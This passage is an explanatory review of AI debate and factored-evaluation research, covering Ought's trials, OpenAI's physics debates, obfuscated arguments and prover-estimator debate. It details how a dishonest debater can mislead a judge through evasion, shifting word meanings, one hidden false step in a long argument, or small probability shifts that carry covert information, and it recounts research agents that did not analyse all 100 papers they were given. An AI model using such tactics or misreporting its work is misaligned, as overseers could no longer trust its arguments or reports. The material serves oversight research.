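Mistakes by the experts contributed to eight of the twelve rejections. Some wrote a main claim that was itself debatable, and some included a sub-claim that was more specific than it had to be. For instance, an expert arguing that the reviewer enjoyed a film might use the sub-claim "the reviewer considers it the best film of the year." The reviewer could have enjoyed the film without thinking that, but under the weakest-link rule, the argument loses if this one sub-claim fails.

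Ought expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence, since they leave room for more quotes. But the rule makes larger trees riskier for true claims. At these settings the method accepted half of the true claims, with about four steps each. If the steps passed or failed independently, each sound step passed about 85% of the time, and an argument with ten sound steps would be accepted only about one time in five. To accept half of such ten-step arguments, the judges would have to pass 93% of sound steps, so splitting an argument further helps only if it makes each step much easier to judge. There was little sign of this in the film trial, though the change from one step to four was perhaps too small to tell.

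### What Ought did next

Ought wanted to use this method to show that a tree of depth 5 could settle more claims than a tree of depth 2, and eventually to have judges assess claims about whole collections of books. It never reported any such trials. Ought later wrote that it had ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the film results came out, and its *Updates* page lists no second report on trials with people.

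Ought turned instead to building Elicit, a software tool that at first helped people make forecasts. Its *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still lists factored evaluation and debate among the "yet unproven approaches" that might train models to exceed human performance on forecasting questions.

Evans (2020) presented the film trial in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* as a way to learn whether debate and related proposals were viable. Wei Dai, an outside researcher, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent. He asked what this implied for such proposals.

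Ought said in a public question-and-answer session in August 2022 that choosing the right task had turned out to be about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. The findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. This seems to me a fair description of the film trial, where the 200-character limit, the ban on explanations or the weakest-link rule could each explain much the same errors. The failures are therefore weak evidence against factored evaluation in general, but Ought still lacked the demonstration it had set out to provide.

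In the same session, Ought named a few researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in the approach. Other groups have since run trials in which the text is hidden from the judge, who again chooses between two answers.

Elicit kept the idea of splitting up questions but dropped the dishonest expert. By 2022 it had become a research assistant, and Ought explained how it might find out whether a medical study was double-blind. It would ask whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. To answer the first question, it would ask whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mention placebos, and finally whether a given paragraph states that there was one. A model can answer the last question by pointing to a phrase, much as the last judge in the Habakkuk case could choose between two quotes. But nobody in this arrangement gains from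 a wrong answer, so it doesn't test whether a judge can withstand a dishonest expert.

In September 2023 Ought spun Elicit off as a separate company and moved most of its staff there. Stuhlmüller still worries about trusting work that looks good. In The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 interview *Radically Better Reasoning*, he described asking several AI research agents to go through about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked afterwards how many they had analysed, they replied that they had not done all 100, as he had come to expect from such models. Elicit tries to prevent this by having the model write out the steps as a small program, which then runs exactly as written. Stuhlmüller considers it an open question how much of the solution is checking the steps and how much is checking the results better.

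## Physics puzzles: arguing about which answer is better

The judges in Ought's trials didn't have the text they were being asked about, but a quote could give them part of it. It is harder to help a judge who lacks the concepts needed to understand an answer. In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI looked for a form of debate that would work for such judges. They also tried hidden texts, but settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When the cube melts, does the water level go down, stay the same or rise?

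The water level stays practically the same when the ice cube melts. The floating cube pushes aside its own weight in water, and the air inside it weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. Somebody who has never thought about floating objects will find this hard to judge, even with the whole puzzle in front of them.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first half-year of this work. Two people who understood a puzzle debated it in front of a judge who didn't. The honest debater defended the right answer, and the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse one. The target was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Barnes and colleagues wanted dishonesty to be at a clear and systematic disadvantage, so a small edge over guessing would not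 have been enough.

The puzzles had to be ones that smart judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no simple, decisive argument for the answer. A question about slinkies caused trouble because nobody could explain the behaviour, although videos show it clearly. A debater who can only say "I have seen it happen" gives the opponent no reasoning to challenge.

### Why free text failed

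At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. Barnes and colleagues planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had no help and judges who had read a single explanation of the right or the wrong answer, much as in consultancy. But the workers rushed, so Barnes and colleagues switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still didn't work reliably.

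One reason was that debaters could evade questions. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so they pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions were unanswered, and the debaters often repeated the most compelling part of their case.

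A more attentive judge would not necessarily do better. As Barnes told Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, a listener who hears two physicists accuse each other of mistakes doesn't know which accusation to look into.

The dishonest debater could also control the framing by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making true claims that pointed to the wrong answer. The honest debater did worse when they could only attack this case than when they presented their own. The later rules therefore have both debaters write at the same time, each presenting a case and attacking the other's.

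More recent evidence also suggests that presentation can sway judges of free-text debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. Each of 369 people read one debate and picked a suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved judgments towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

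The opponent couldn't respond to the trick, though, because the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The result shows that tricks can work when nobody points them out, but an opponent who notices them might reduce their effect.

### One narrow point decides the debate

Barnes and colleagues divided the debate into rounds to stop the evasion. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in all. They then write objections to each other's claims, under the same limit. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round is about only one challenged objection. The debate ends when it reaches its maximum number of rounds or no challenged objection is left. The judge then decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the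 whole debate.

Christiano, replying to Demski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), explained that if a debate about X runs into a disagreement about Y, the judge decides only the disagreement about Y. A debater gains nothing by changing the subject, because the judge no longer cares about anything else. Somebody still has to choose which disagreement to pursue, and the debaters are better placed to do it because they usually know where the mistake is, while the judge would only be guessing.

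In 2019 the dishonest debater chose which question to pursue next, to make the test hard. Another option was to pick a debater at random to choose each time, but then the dishonest debater could return to the same question on each of their turns, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the remedy, which was to deduct a small part of the debater's score for each choice.

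Suppose a debater gains one point for winning and loses 0.05 points for each choice they make. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach the mistake loses 0.2 points but gains one by winning. A dishonest debater can make as many choices as they like, but they will never find a mistake if the honest debater hasn't made one. Without the deduction, a losing debater could force a draw by steering the debate towards a question nobody can settle. Barnes considered this as serious as losing, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

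If one narrow point, Y, decides everything, a debater with a hopeless case overall might still win because they happen to be right about Y. Christiano told Demski that newer rules would return to X after the debate about Y, so a debater who had made an untenable claim about X would eventually be penalized for it.

It is also unclear how the judge should treat points that the debaters didn't pursue. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that if a debater conceded an objection, the judge would probably have accepted it as valid, but they doubted that this assumption was right. Suppose the honest debater has an 85% chance of winning after conceding an objection and an 80% chance if the debate turns on it. The honest debater will concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection.

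### "Better" instead of "true"

The 2019 rules mostly concerned claims, and it can be hard to say whether a claim is true. Barnes and Christiano's example is "The King of France is bald", which is neither clearly true nor clearly false because France has no king. The ice puzzle has the same difficulty, because "the water level stays the same" is, strictly speaking, false. The air in and around the ice makes a tiny difference, and a dishonest debater could spend a whole debate proving the claim false.

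By the end of 2020, the debaters argued about which of two answers to a question was better. The dishonest debater can still mention the minute difference, but must show that it makes a rival answer, such as "the glass will overflow", better. Cautious answers also benefit. Christiano expected a judge who had seen little support for X to prefer "I don't know but I suspect X" to "definitely X".

The supporting claims changed in the same way. Each debater now gives several sub-questions with answers, and the opponent may propose a different answer to any of them. So every step is a choice between two answers, as in Ought's scheme, but here the debaters write the sub-questions, and each is still trying to win the whole debate.

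A dishonest debater can still mislead by saying only true things. Suppose they argue that the water level will rise when the ice melts, and support this with three answers: part of the ice floats above the surface, that part runs into the glass as water when it melts, and pouring water into a glass raises the level. All three answers are correct, but the honest debater has to dispute one of them to take the debate further.

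Barnes and Christiano therefore add one more question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can accept the other three answers and dispute only the answer to this question. In the next round, they can point out that the ice below the surface shrinks as it melts, which makes room for the water from above.

The second expert in Ought's film trial could have used this question against the misleading argument about the banned film. It is much like "How strong is that argument?" in the Habakkuk case, but it compares both sides' arguments at once. The judge may find it as hard as the original puzzle, so the debaters may have to break it down too.

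### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Narrow rounds also made it easier to mislead with an ambiguous word. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "Displacement" here can refer to the ice alone or to the ice together with the air inside it. More of the ice is under water after the air escapes, but it takes up only as much room below the surface as the ice and air did together before, so the water level does not rise.

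If the honest debater says that the displacement doesn't increase, the dishonest debater replies that they meant only the ice. If the honest debater says that the water won't spill over, the dishonest debater goes back to the ice and air together. Each reply looks sensible to a judge focused on one disputed point. Explaining the switch in 250 characters worked only sometimes. The judge also can't simply punish vague language, because the honest debater will say vague things too.

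Barnes first considered making the debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began. She gave this up because nobody could list them all, especially with an opponent looking for a question the list didn't cover. A conversation with Chelsea Voss led to a better idea, which the researchers called cross-examination. They save a copy of the debater when the debater makes a statement, and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent wants to attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning.

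The opponent can ask the copy the same question several times and show the judge any of the replies. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy consistently says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from a larger displacement to spilling water. If the copy consistently includes the air, the debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If the replies contradict one another, the debater shows the judge the contradiction. A copy might also refuse to give a clear answer, and Barnes and colleagues could only hope that showing the judge the refusal would be enough.

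An example about counting primes shows how the rounds and the questioning fit together. There are eight primes up to 20 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says there are nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater | Honest debater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20. | There are eight. |
| 2 | There are five primes up to 10. | There are four. |
| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10. | There is only one. |

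The dishonest debater has to add a prime somewhere to get to nine, and adds it below 10. To defend five primes up to 10, they count three up to 5, which is correct, and two "between 5 and 10". That range contains two primes, 5 and 7, only if "between" includes 5, which the debater has already counted. Otherwise it contains only 7.

Before choosing what to attack, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using "<", ">" and "=". The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. That makes the claim about two primes false, so the honest debater objects to it, and they debate it in the third round. The judge reads the copy's definition, checks 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and finds one prime. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the two primes and objected that three primes and two primes no longer add up to five different primes.

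In this example, the honest debater could have cleared up the word's meaning with an ordinary objection. Cross-examination matters more when an argument has too many vague terms to define in the space the judge can read. The questioning takes place outside the debate, and the judge sees only the replies a debater chooses to show. In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems ideal debaters could settle, from PSPACE to NEXP, where even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

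Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters needed a substitute. In one version, if a reply surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to where the vague statement first came up, and the questioner could choose differently from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. In another version, each debater has a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers in the debater's place. This gives the debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

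AI models are easy to copy, but the training might be unstable. A dishonest model would want its replies to match those of its copies but surprise its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't secretly agree on it. They suspected this game has no stable solution.

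### When 99.99% beats an honest 98%

Debaters are often unsure, and an honest one should be able to say so. But if debaters are rewarded only for winning, stating an honest probability is a losing strategy.

Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, given everything the debaters know. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The judge then finds out whether the claim is true and prefers whoever came closer. The claim turns out true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater wins because 99.99% is closer. The honest debater wins only the other two times. Training a model to win these debates would therefore teach it to exaggerate.

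Barnes and Christiano's solution was to train debaters to maximise their average score, and to calculate the score in a way that takes into account how wrong each debater was. They use a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a debater does best on average by stating the probability they believe. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability they had assigned to what turned out to be the case. The honest debater's lead over the dishonest one is then

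$$\ln\frac{0.98}{0.9999} \approx -0.02 \ \text{ if the claim is true,} \qquad \ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx 5.3 \ \text{ if it is false.}$$

Over 100 such debates, the honest debater loses about 2 points in the 98 where the claim is true and gains about 10.6 in the two where it is false. They win only two debates but finish 8.6 points ahead. If the true probability is $p$ and the rival states $q$, the average lead of a debater who states $p$ is

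$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is positive unless $q$ equals $p$.

The calculation assumes that the judge finds out correctly whether the claim is true. If the judge gets this wrong 5% of the time, true claims sometimes fail and false ones sometimes pass, and the judge will accept the claim in

$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 93\%$$

of cases. A debater who says 93% then earns more on average than one who says 98%. The scoring rule rewards a good prediction of the judge's verdict, which is the same as an honest probability only if the judge is reliable.

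Stated probabilities can also mislead when claims depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that the honest answer is wrong because A and B are both true. The honest debater knows that A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If the honest debater gives each a probability of 50%, the judge may conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have a debater answer each of the opponent's questions assuming that the opponent's earlier answers were right. The honest debater can then say 50% for A, and 0% for B if A is true.

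The later protocol for doubly-efficient debate also has a debater state a probability for each step of a computation, but it uses no such score. The opponent can stop at any step and dispute the probability, and the judge then estimates the true value from repeated samples. Because these estimates are never exact, the judge has to tolerate small errors. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can change many of the probabilities by amounts too small to be rejected, and so pass on information unrelated to the question while still winning with the right verdict.

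### Looking for people who could beat the rules

In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for volunteers who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed a dishonest debater should be able to win. They would face trained honest debaters, mostly on the harder puzzles from *Thinking Physics*. The judges had five minutes and judged only the final round. If the volunteers failed, Barnes planned to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

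By then the researchers chose only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they would be attentive but still need help. Debaters who were unsure what a puzzle meant could ask someone who knew about as much physics as the judge but didn't know the answer or what the debaters had said.

Barnes and Christiano published no success rate, so readers can't tell how close the debates came to the 90% target. Barnes later told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work, which consisted largely of playing the game, seeing how it failed and changing the rules. The failures are informative because a trick that works for a person with a 250-character limit would probably be available to a capable model. The evidence that the rule changes work is weaker, consisting mostly of worked examples and the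 researchers' own impressions. The changes also don't help against an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

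## Does RSA-2048 have prime factors? Arguments whose flaw cannot be found

A debater can be sure that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in December 2020, after seeing dishonest debaters use such arguments in the physics debates. What they call an obfuscated argument supports a wrong answer with many steps. Only a few are false, and neither debater knows which ones.

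Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, has prime factors smaller than itself. It does, because its makers produced it by multiplying two large primes, which they kept secret. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors quickly, but proving that they exist is easy. If an odd number $n$ is prime, then $2^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. For $n = 15$, $2^{14}$ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime. This proof doesn't require finding the factors 3 and 5, and refined versions of the calculation work on numbers with hundreds of digits.

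The honest debater runs such a test and defends it in two steps, arguing that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is never wrong when it reports factors. The dishonest debater also argues in two steps, claiming that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. They choose X so that both steps seem about equally likely.

At least one of the dishonest steps is false, but the honest debater can't say which. A debater who could always tell could find a factor by asking about roughly a thousand values of X in turn, halving the range each time. So the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma.

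### What the judge sees

| | Honest argument | Dishonest argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | RSA-2048 has factors. | RSA-2048 has no factors. |
| Steps | The lemma is true. The lemma implies that the test is reliable. | No factor is below X. No factor is above X. |
| Opponent's objection | One of these steps is wrong, but it is unclear which. | One of these steps is wrong, but it is unclear which. |
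| Result of checking a small step | It is always correct. | It is almost always correct. |

The last row is the only difference a judge can see from the debate itself, and it is very small if the arguments are long. Suppose each argument breaks down into 1,024 small steps, and the dishonest one contains a single false step. A judge who starts at even odds, checks 100 random steps of one argument and finds them all correct should be only about 53% sure that the argument is sound.

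This assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps would reject about ten in either argument, which makes the one false step hard to notice. Barnes and Christiano saw something similar when they wrote out honest arguments for their physics puzzles. The argument trees had around 30 claims with less than half of each tree written out. At the bottom of a tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

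### A construction with exactly one false step

Barnes and Christiano also show how to build such an argument in formal logic. Let $F$ be the false claim that the dishonest debater must defend. The debater picks a statement $A$ that is equally likely to be true or false, as far as anyone in the debate can tell, and argues:

1. $A$
2. $A \Rightarrow F$

The arrow means "implies", and an implication is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. Since $F$ is false, the first claim is false if $A$ is false, and the second is false if $A$ is true. So exactly one of the two is false.

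If the honest debater asks for more support, the dishonest debater picks two more even-odds statements, $B$ and $C$, and splits each claim again:

- 1.1: $B \Rightarrow A$
- 1.2: $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$
- 2.1: $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$
- 2.2: $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together prove $A$, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together prove $A \Rightarrow F$. There are four cases:

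| $A$ | Other statement that matters | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | $B$ is true | 1.1 |
| False | $B$ is false | 1.2 |
| True | $C$ is true | 2.1 |
| True | $C$ is false | 2.2 |

If $A$ is true, for example, claims 1.1 and 1.2 are both true because each has a true right side. But $A \Rightarrow F$ is false, so 2.1 is false if $C$ is true. If $C$ is false, 2.1 is true and 2.2 is false. If the three statements are independent, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one.

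The debater supports $A$ with $B \Rightarrow A$ instead of simply $B$ to avoid adding new mistakes. If $A$ is true, $B \Rightarrow A$ is always true, but $B$ might be false, and the tree would then contain a second false claim for the honest debater to find.

The debater can keep splitting in this way, and there will still be only one false claim at the bottom. After $d$ levels, a random check finds it with probability

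$$\frac{1}{2^d}.$$

That is 1 in 1,024 for ten levels and less than one in a million for twenty.

The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, has about an even chance of being true otherwise, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the wrong answer, then defends each of these two claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

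Expert knowledge doesn't necessarily help the opponent. A physicist knows from the conservation of energy that a perpetual-motion machine can't work. But if the inventor presents forty calculations of the forces on its parts, the physicist may not know which one is wrong. The physicist could argue from the conservation of energy instead, but would have to convince the judge that this law has no exceptions.

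### When the best argument for a wrong answer has no known reply

A judge who asks for the best argument that "no factors" is better than "has factors" will get the argument about X, and then ask how strong it is. In the Habakkuk case, the honest expert could refute the argument with a specific claim, which the judge could check with a quote. Here the honest expert can say only that the argument is wrong.

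Either of the factors would refute the argument, and anyone with a computer could check it with a single division. So Demski's assumption that every bad argument has a defeater people can understand is true here, but it doesn't help because nobody can find the defeater.

This also affects what a judge can learn from a weak argument. In the earlier example, 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones had a strong argument for them, so a weak argument for an answer was evidence against it. If experts can produce arguments that nobody can refute for 80% of wrong answers too, the judge learns nothing from how strong an argument is.

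The mirror question can still lead the judge to the right answer if that answer has a short argument. The judge can ask for the best argument that "has factors" is better and check the whole proof that the test works. They then know that the argument about X contains a mistake, even if nobody can find it. The problem is harder when only a long and fragile argument can support the right answer. Barnes and Christiano think this is common, because experts often have good reason to be 90% confident but can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

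Factored evaluation has the same problem, even if no expert wants to mislead the judge. Suppose the judge divides the possible prime factors into 1,024 ranges and asks separately whether each range contains one. As far as anyone can tell, every range is equally likely to. An expert who earns a reward for each correct reply does best by always saying no. At least 1,022 of these replies are correct, because there are only two prime factors, but together they imply that RSA-2048 has no prime factors.

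In the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's post, Barnes explained that a breakdown into questions the model can't answer serves as an obfuscated argument here. The judge may have to go through the whole tree of questions to tell it from a good one.

### Objections and attempted repairs

Barnes and Christiano did not think that the RSA example itself would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof that a test works is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. The judge could then reject arguments like the one about X. But the difference is less obvious in other cases, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

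One commenter suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach makes things messy. Debate is not very good at conveying that sort of knowledge to a judge.

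The judge can't reject all long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments may look like that too. The judge also can't require debaters to give the reasons that actually convinced them, because an honest expert may have relied on an intuition that they can't justify to a layperson without a much longer argument.

Another suggestion was to make both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, so that each can quote any unsupported passage in the other's. Barnes replied that this works if the argument is short enough to write out. The doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation this way, but debate can then settle only problems in a class called MA, not everything in PSPACE. For problems in MA, an expert can write out a proof that a fast judge, who may use random numbers, can check.

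Writing out every step can make an argument very long. If an AI model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps. A debate that expands only the disputed step would need about 2,000, but the honest debater must know which step to dispute.

A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer her own sub-questions. Bob multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, he can prove it. This only works if Bob can make up questions that look like the real ones and whose answers he knows. He can do this for factoring, but for some other cryptographic problems, making up such a question is as hard as solving one. The copy could also admit that it doesn't know, and Bob would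 then need to show that the original question was equally hard.

### Prover-estimator debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a model trained by debate is safe. This safety case requires a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. For a choice between two answers, the question could be whether the first is better than the second.

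The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws "yes" with this probability and "no" otherwise. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns a small opening reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false sub-claims.
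4. The computer draws one combination and works out whether it would make the current claim true. Alice earns or loses a reward depending on how this compares with Bob's earlier probability and whether she got the direction of his error right.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
6. At the bottom, a human judge decides whether the last claim is true, and this verdict replaces the computer's draw.

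Let $\hat p$ be Bob's probability for the current claim, and let $z$ be 1 if the draw makes it true and 0 if not. Let $a$ be $1$ if Alice said "too low", $-1$ if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". With $k$ levels left, she earns

$$\frac{1}{\rho^k}\, a\,(z - \hat p),$$

and Bob loses the same amount. The number $\rho$ is greater than 1, so the reward grows as $k$ falls.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no factors. She names four ranges that could contain the smaller factor and claims, for each, that it does not. Neither debater knows which range contains the factor, but Bob has run the test, so he gives her main claim a probability of 0. He also says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination of true and false sub-claims he considers possible makes the main claim false, so his probabilities are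 consistent and Alice earns nothing.

Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of sub-claims because giving each one 75% doesn't determine the chance that all four are true. If the sub-claims were independent, that chance would be 32%, which would contradict the 0% he gave the main claim.

Alice now picks a range, for which Bob's probability is 75%, and says that this is too low. If the judge can check the range directly, she earns on average

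$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.$$

Saying "too high" would earn her nothing on average either. She also missed the opening reward, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right. An honest Alice who said that RSA-2048 has factors would have earned it. So Bob can make the false answer unprofitable without finding the factor.

### Why the argument must be stable

The same tactic can help a dishonest Bob. Suppose Alice is right, and her claim follows from ten sub-claims that all have to be true. Bob falsely says that exactly one is false, but that he doesn't know which. He gives her main claim a probability of 0 and each sub-claim 90%, so he is off by only 10 percentage points on whichever one she picks. If she splits that one into ten parts, he can reduce his error to one point, and so on. An honest Bob's answers in the RSA example follow the same pattern, so the protocol provides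 no way to distinguish him from a dishonest one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. If each sub-claim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, then the verdict on the main claim may change with a probability of at most

$$\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

This $\rho$ is the fractional block sensitivity from the Habakkuk section. It is 10 for the ten sub-claims that must all be true, and 4 for a majority claim that two thirds of published papers support. Bob can't make the majority claim false without being at least 25 percentage points off on some paper, so Alice has an error to point out.

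Their main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every sub-question correctly and has a stable argument of depth $d$, she can earn an average of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

against any Bob. Lying doesn't pay for Bob, because the rewards he loses in later rounds are worth more than what he gains at the start. And whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

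$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that he can shrink by computing more. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256 on average, whereas one who is right half the time earns at most 1/512 plus the margin. If Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, she does best by being right on nearly every question.

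The second part doesn't require a stable argument. An unstable argument for a wrong answer is therefore not rewarded on average, but an unstable argument for a right answer may also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it safer for a right answer to lose than for a wrong one to win.

The bound on Bob's effort is less encouraging, because it grows roughly as $8^q$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each step. Bob needs a probability for every combination of sub-claims. This factor is already about a billion for ten sub-claims, and the clearest examples of stable arguments have many. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the right answers. Nobody has those answers in practice, so training would have to find him some other way.

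The main theorem in the 2025 preprint contained an error because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it by using the separate probability of each sub-claim.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents the original protocol to a wider audience. Barnes replied that she was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. The protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post, and it excludes proofs in which every step has to be correct. Irving agreed and stressed that both debaters must have access to the same knowledge. If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, she may hide mistakes that only she can find.

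### What a later protocol changes

The debate Li and colleagues propose, described in the Habakkuk section, works for the same stable arguments. Bob picks sub-claims at random instead of estimating probabilities, so he doesn't have to know which ones are true or how Alice tends to argue.

This guarantees Bob a known minimum chance of catching each wrong answer, whatever Alice does. Prover-estimator debate ensures only that Alice does badly on average if she often gives wrong answers. In the new protocol, honesty is also the best strategy for each debater regardless of what the other does, so developers wouldn't need to train Bob to respond to one particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

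The new protocol still fails on the formal construction. Each split there has two claims that must both be true, so its sensitivity is 2. After ten levels, Bob's chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024, the same as for a random check. Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that any method that can only ask the human judge questions needs at least 922 judgments, about nine tenths of the number of claims at the bottom, to be right 95% of the time on a tree of this shape.

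A better protocol would have to use something other than the judge's answers. In some classical results on proofs, the person checking a computation can use the program behind it, but nobody has access to such a program for human judgment. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could help.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and has a single expert prove the result of a computation that relies on human judgments. One version requires that the result stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgments are wrong, so it also doesn't cover arguments that a single mistake can ruin.

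### Arguments in ordinary language

These theorems assume that everyone agrees in advance how the truth of a claim depends on its sub-claims. Such a rule is easy to agree on for a claim like "most papers support this", but few ordinary arguments come with one. A surgeon who gives five reasons for an operation doesn't say how many of them could be wrong before the advice changes, so nobody can calculate how sensitive the argument is to errors in those reasons.

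Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that a true answer has a stable argument if enough independent pieces of evidence support it. But it isn't clear that people can tell when evidence is independent, since ten papers may all rely on the same faulty dataset. We also don't know how often a model has such evidence for what it knows. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate without ever seeing a translation. It may be right about what a sentence means and still have no argument that a person could follow.

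In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate. Each debate was about whether a single proposed answer to a question about a long passage was correct, and a stronger model judged the final claims. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably become more accurate, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the sub-claims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50% although it could see the passage.

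Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the rewards and the way models learn, not only model size. Their experiment can't really separate the two, because the models had between one and eight billion parameters and the debates were shallow. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they don't think their results refute the theory.

Mistakes by the judge may make learning even harder. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that in some learning problems, each wrong verdict can cause many wrong answers. More training doesn't necessarily bring the debaters' error rate down to the judge's.

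It is also unclear how often people or models can construct obfuscated arguments outside mathematics. In 2020, Barnes said that her group had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments. In 2025, Irving thought that most experiments since then had been too weak to detect the problem.

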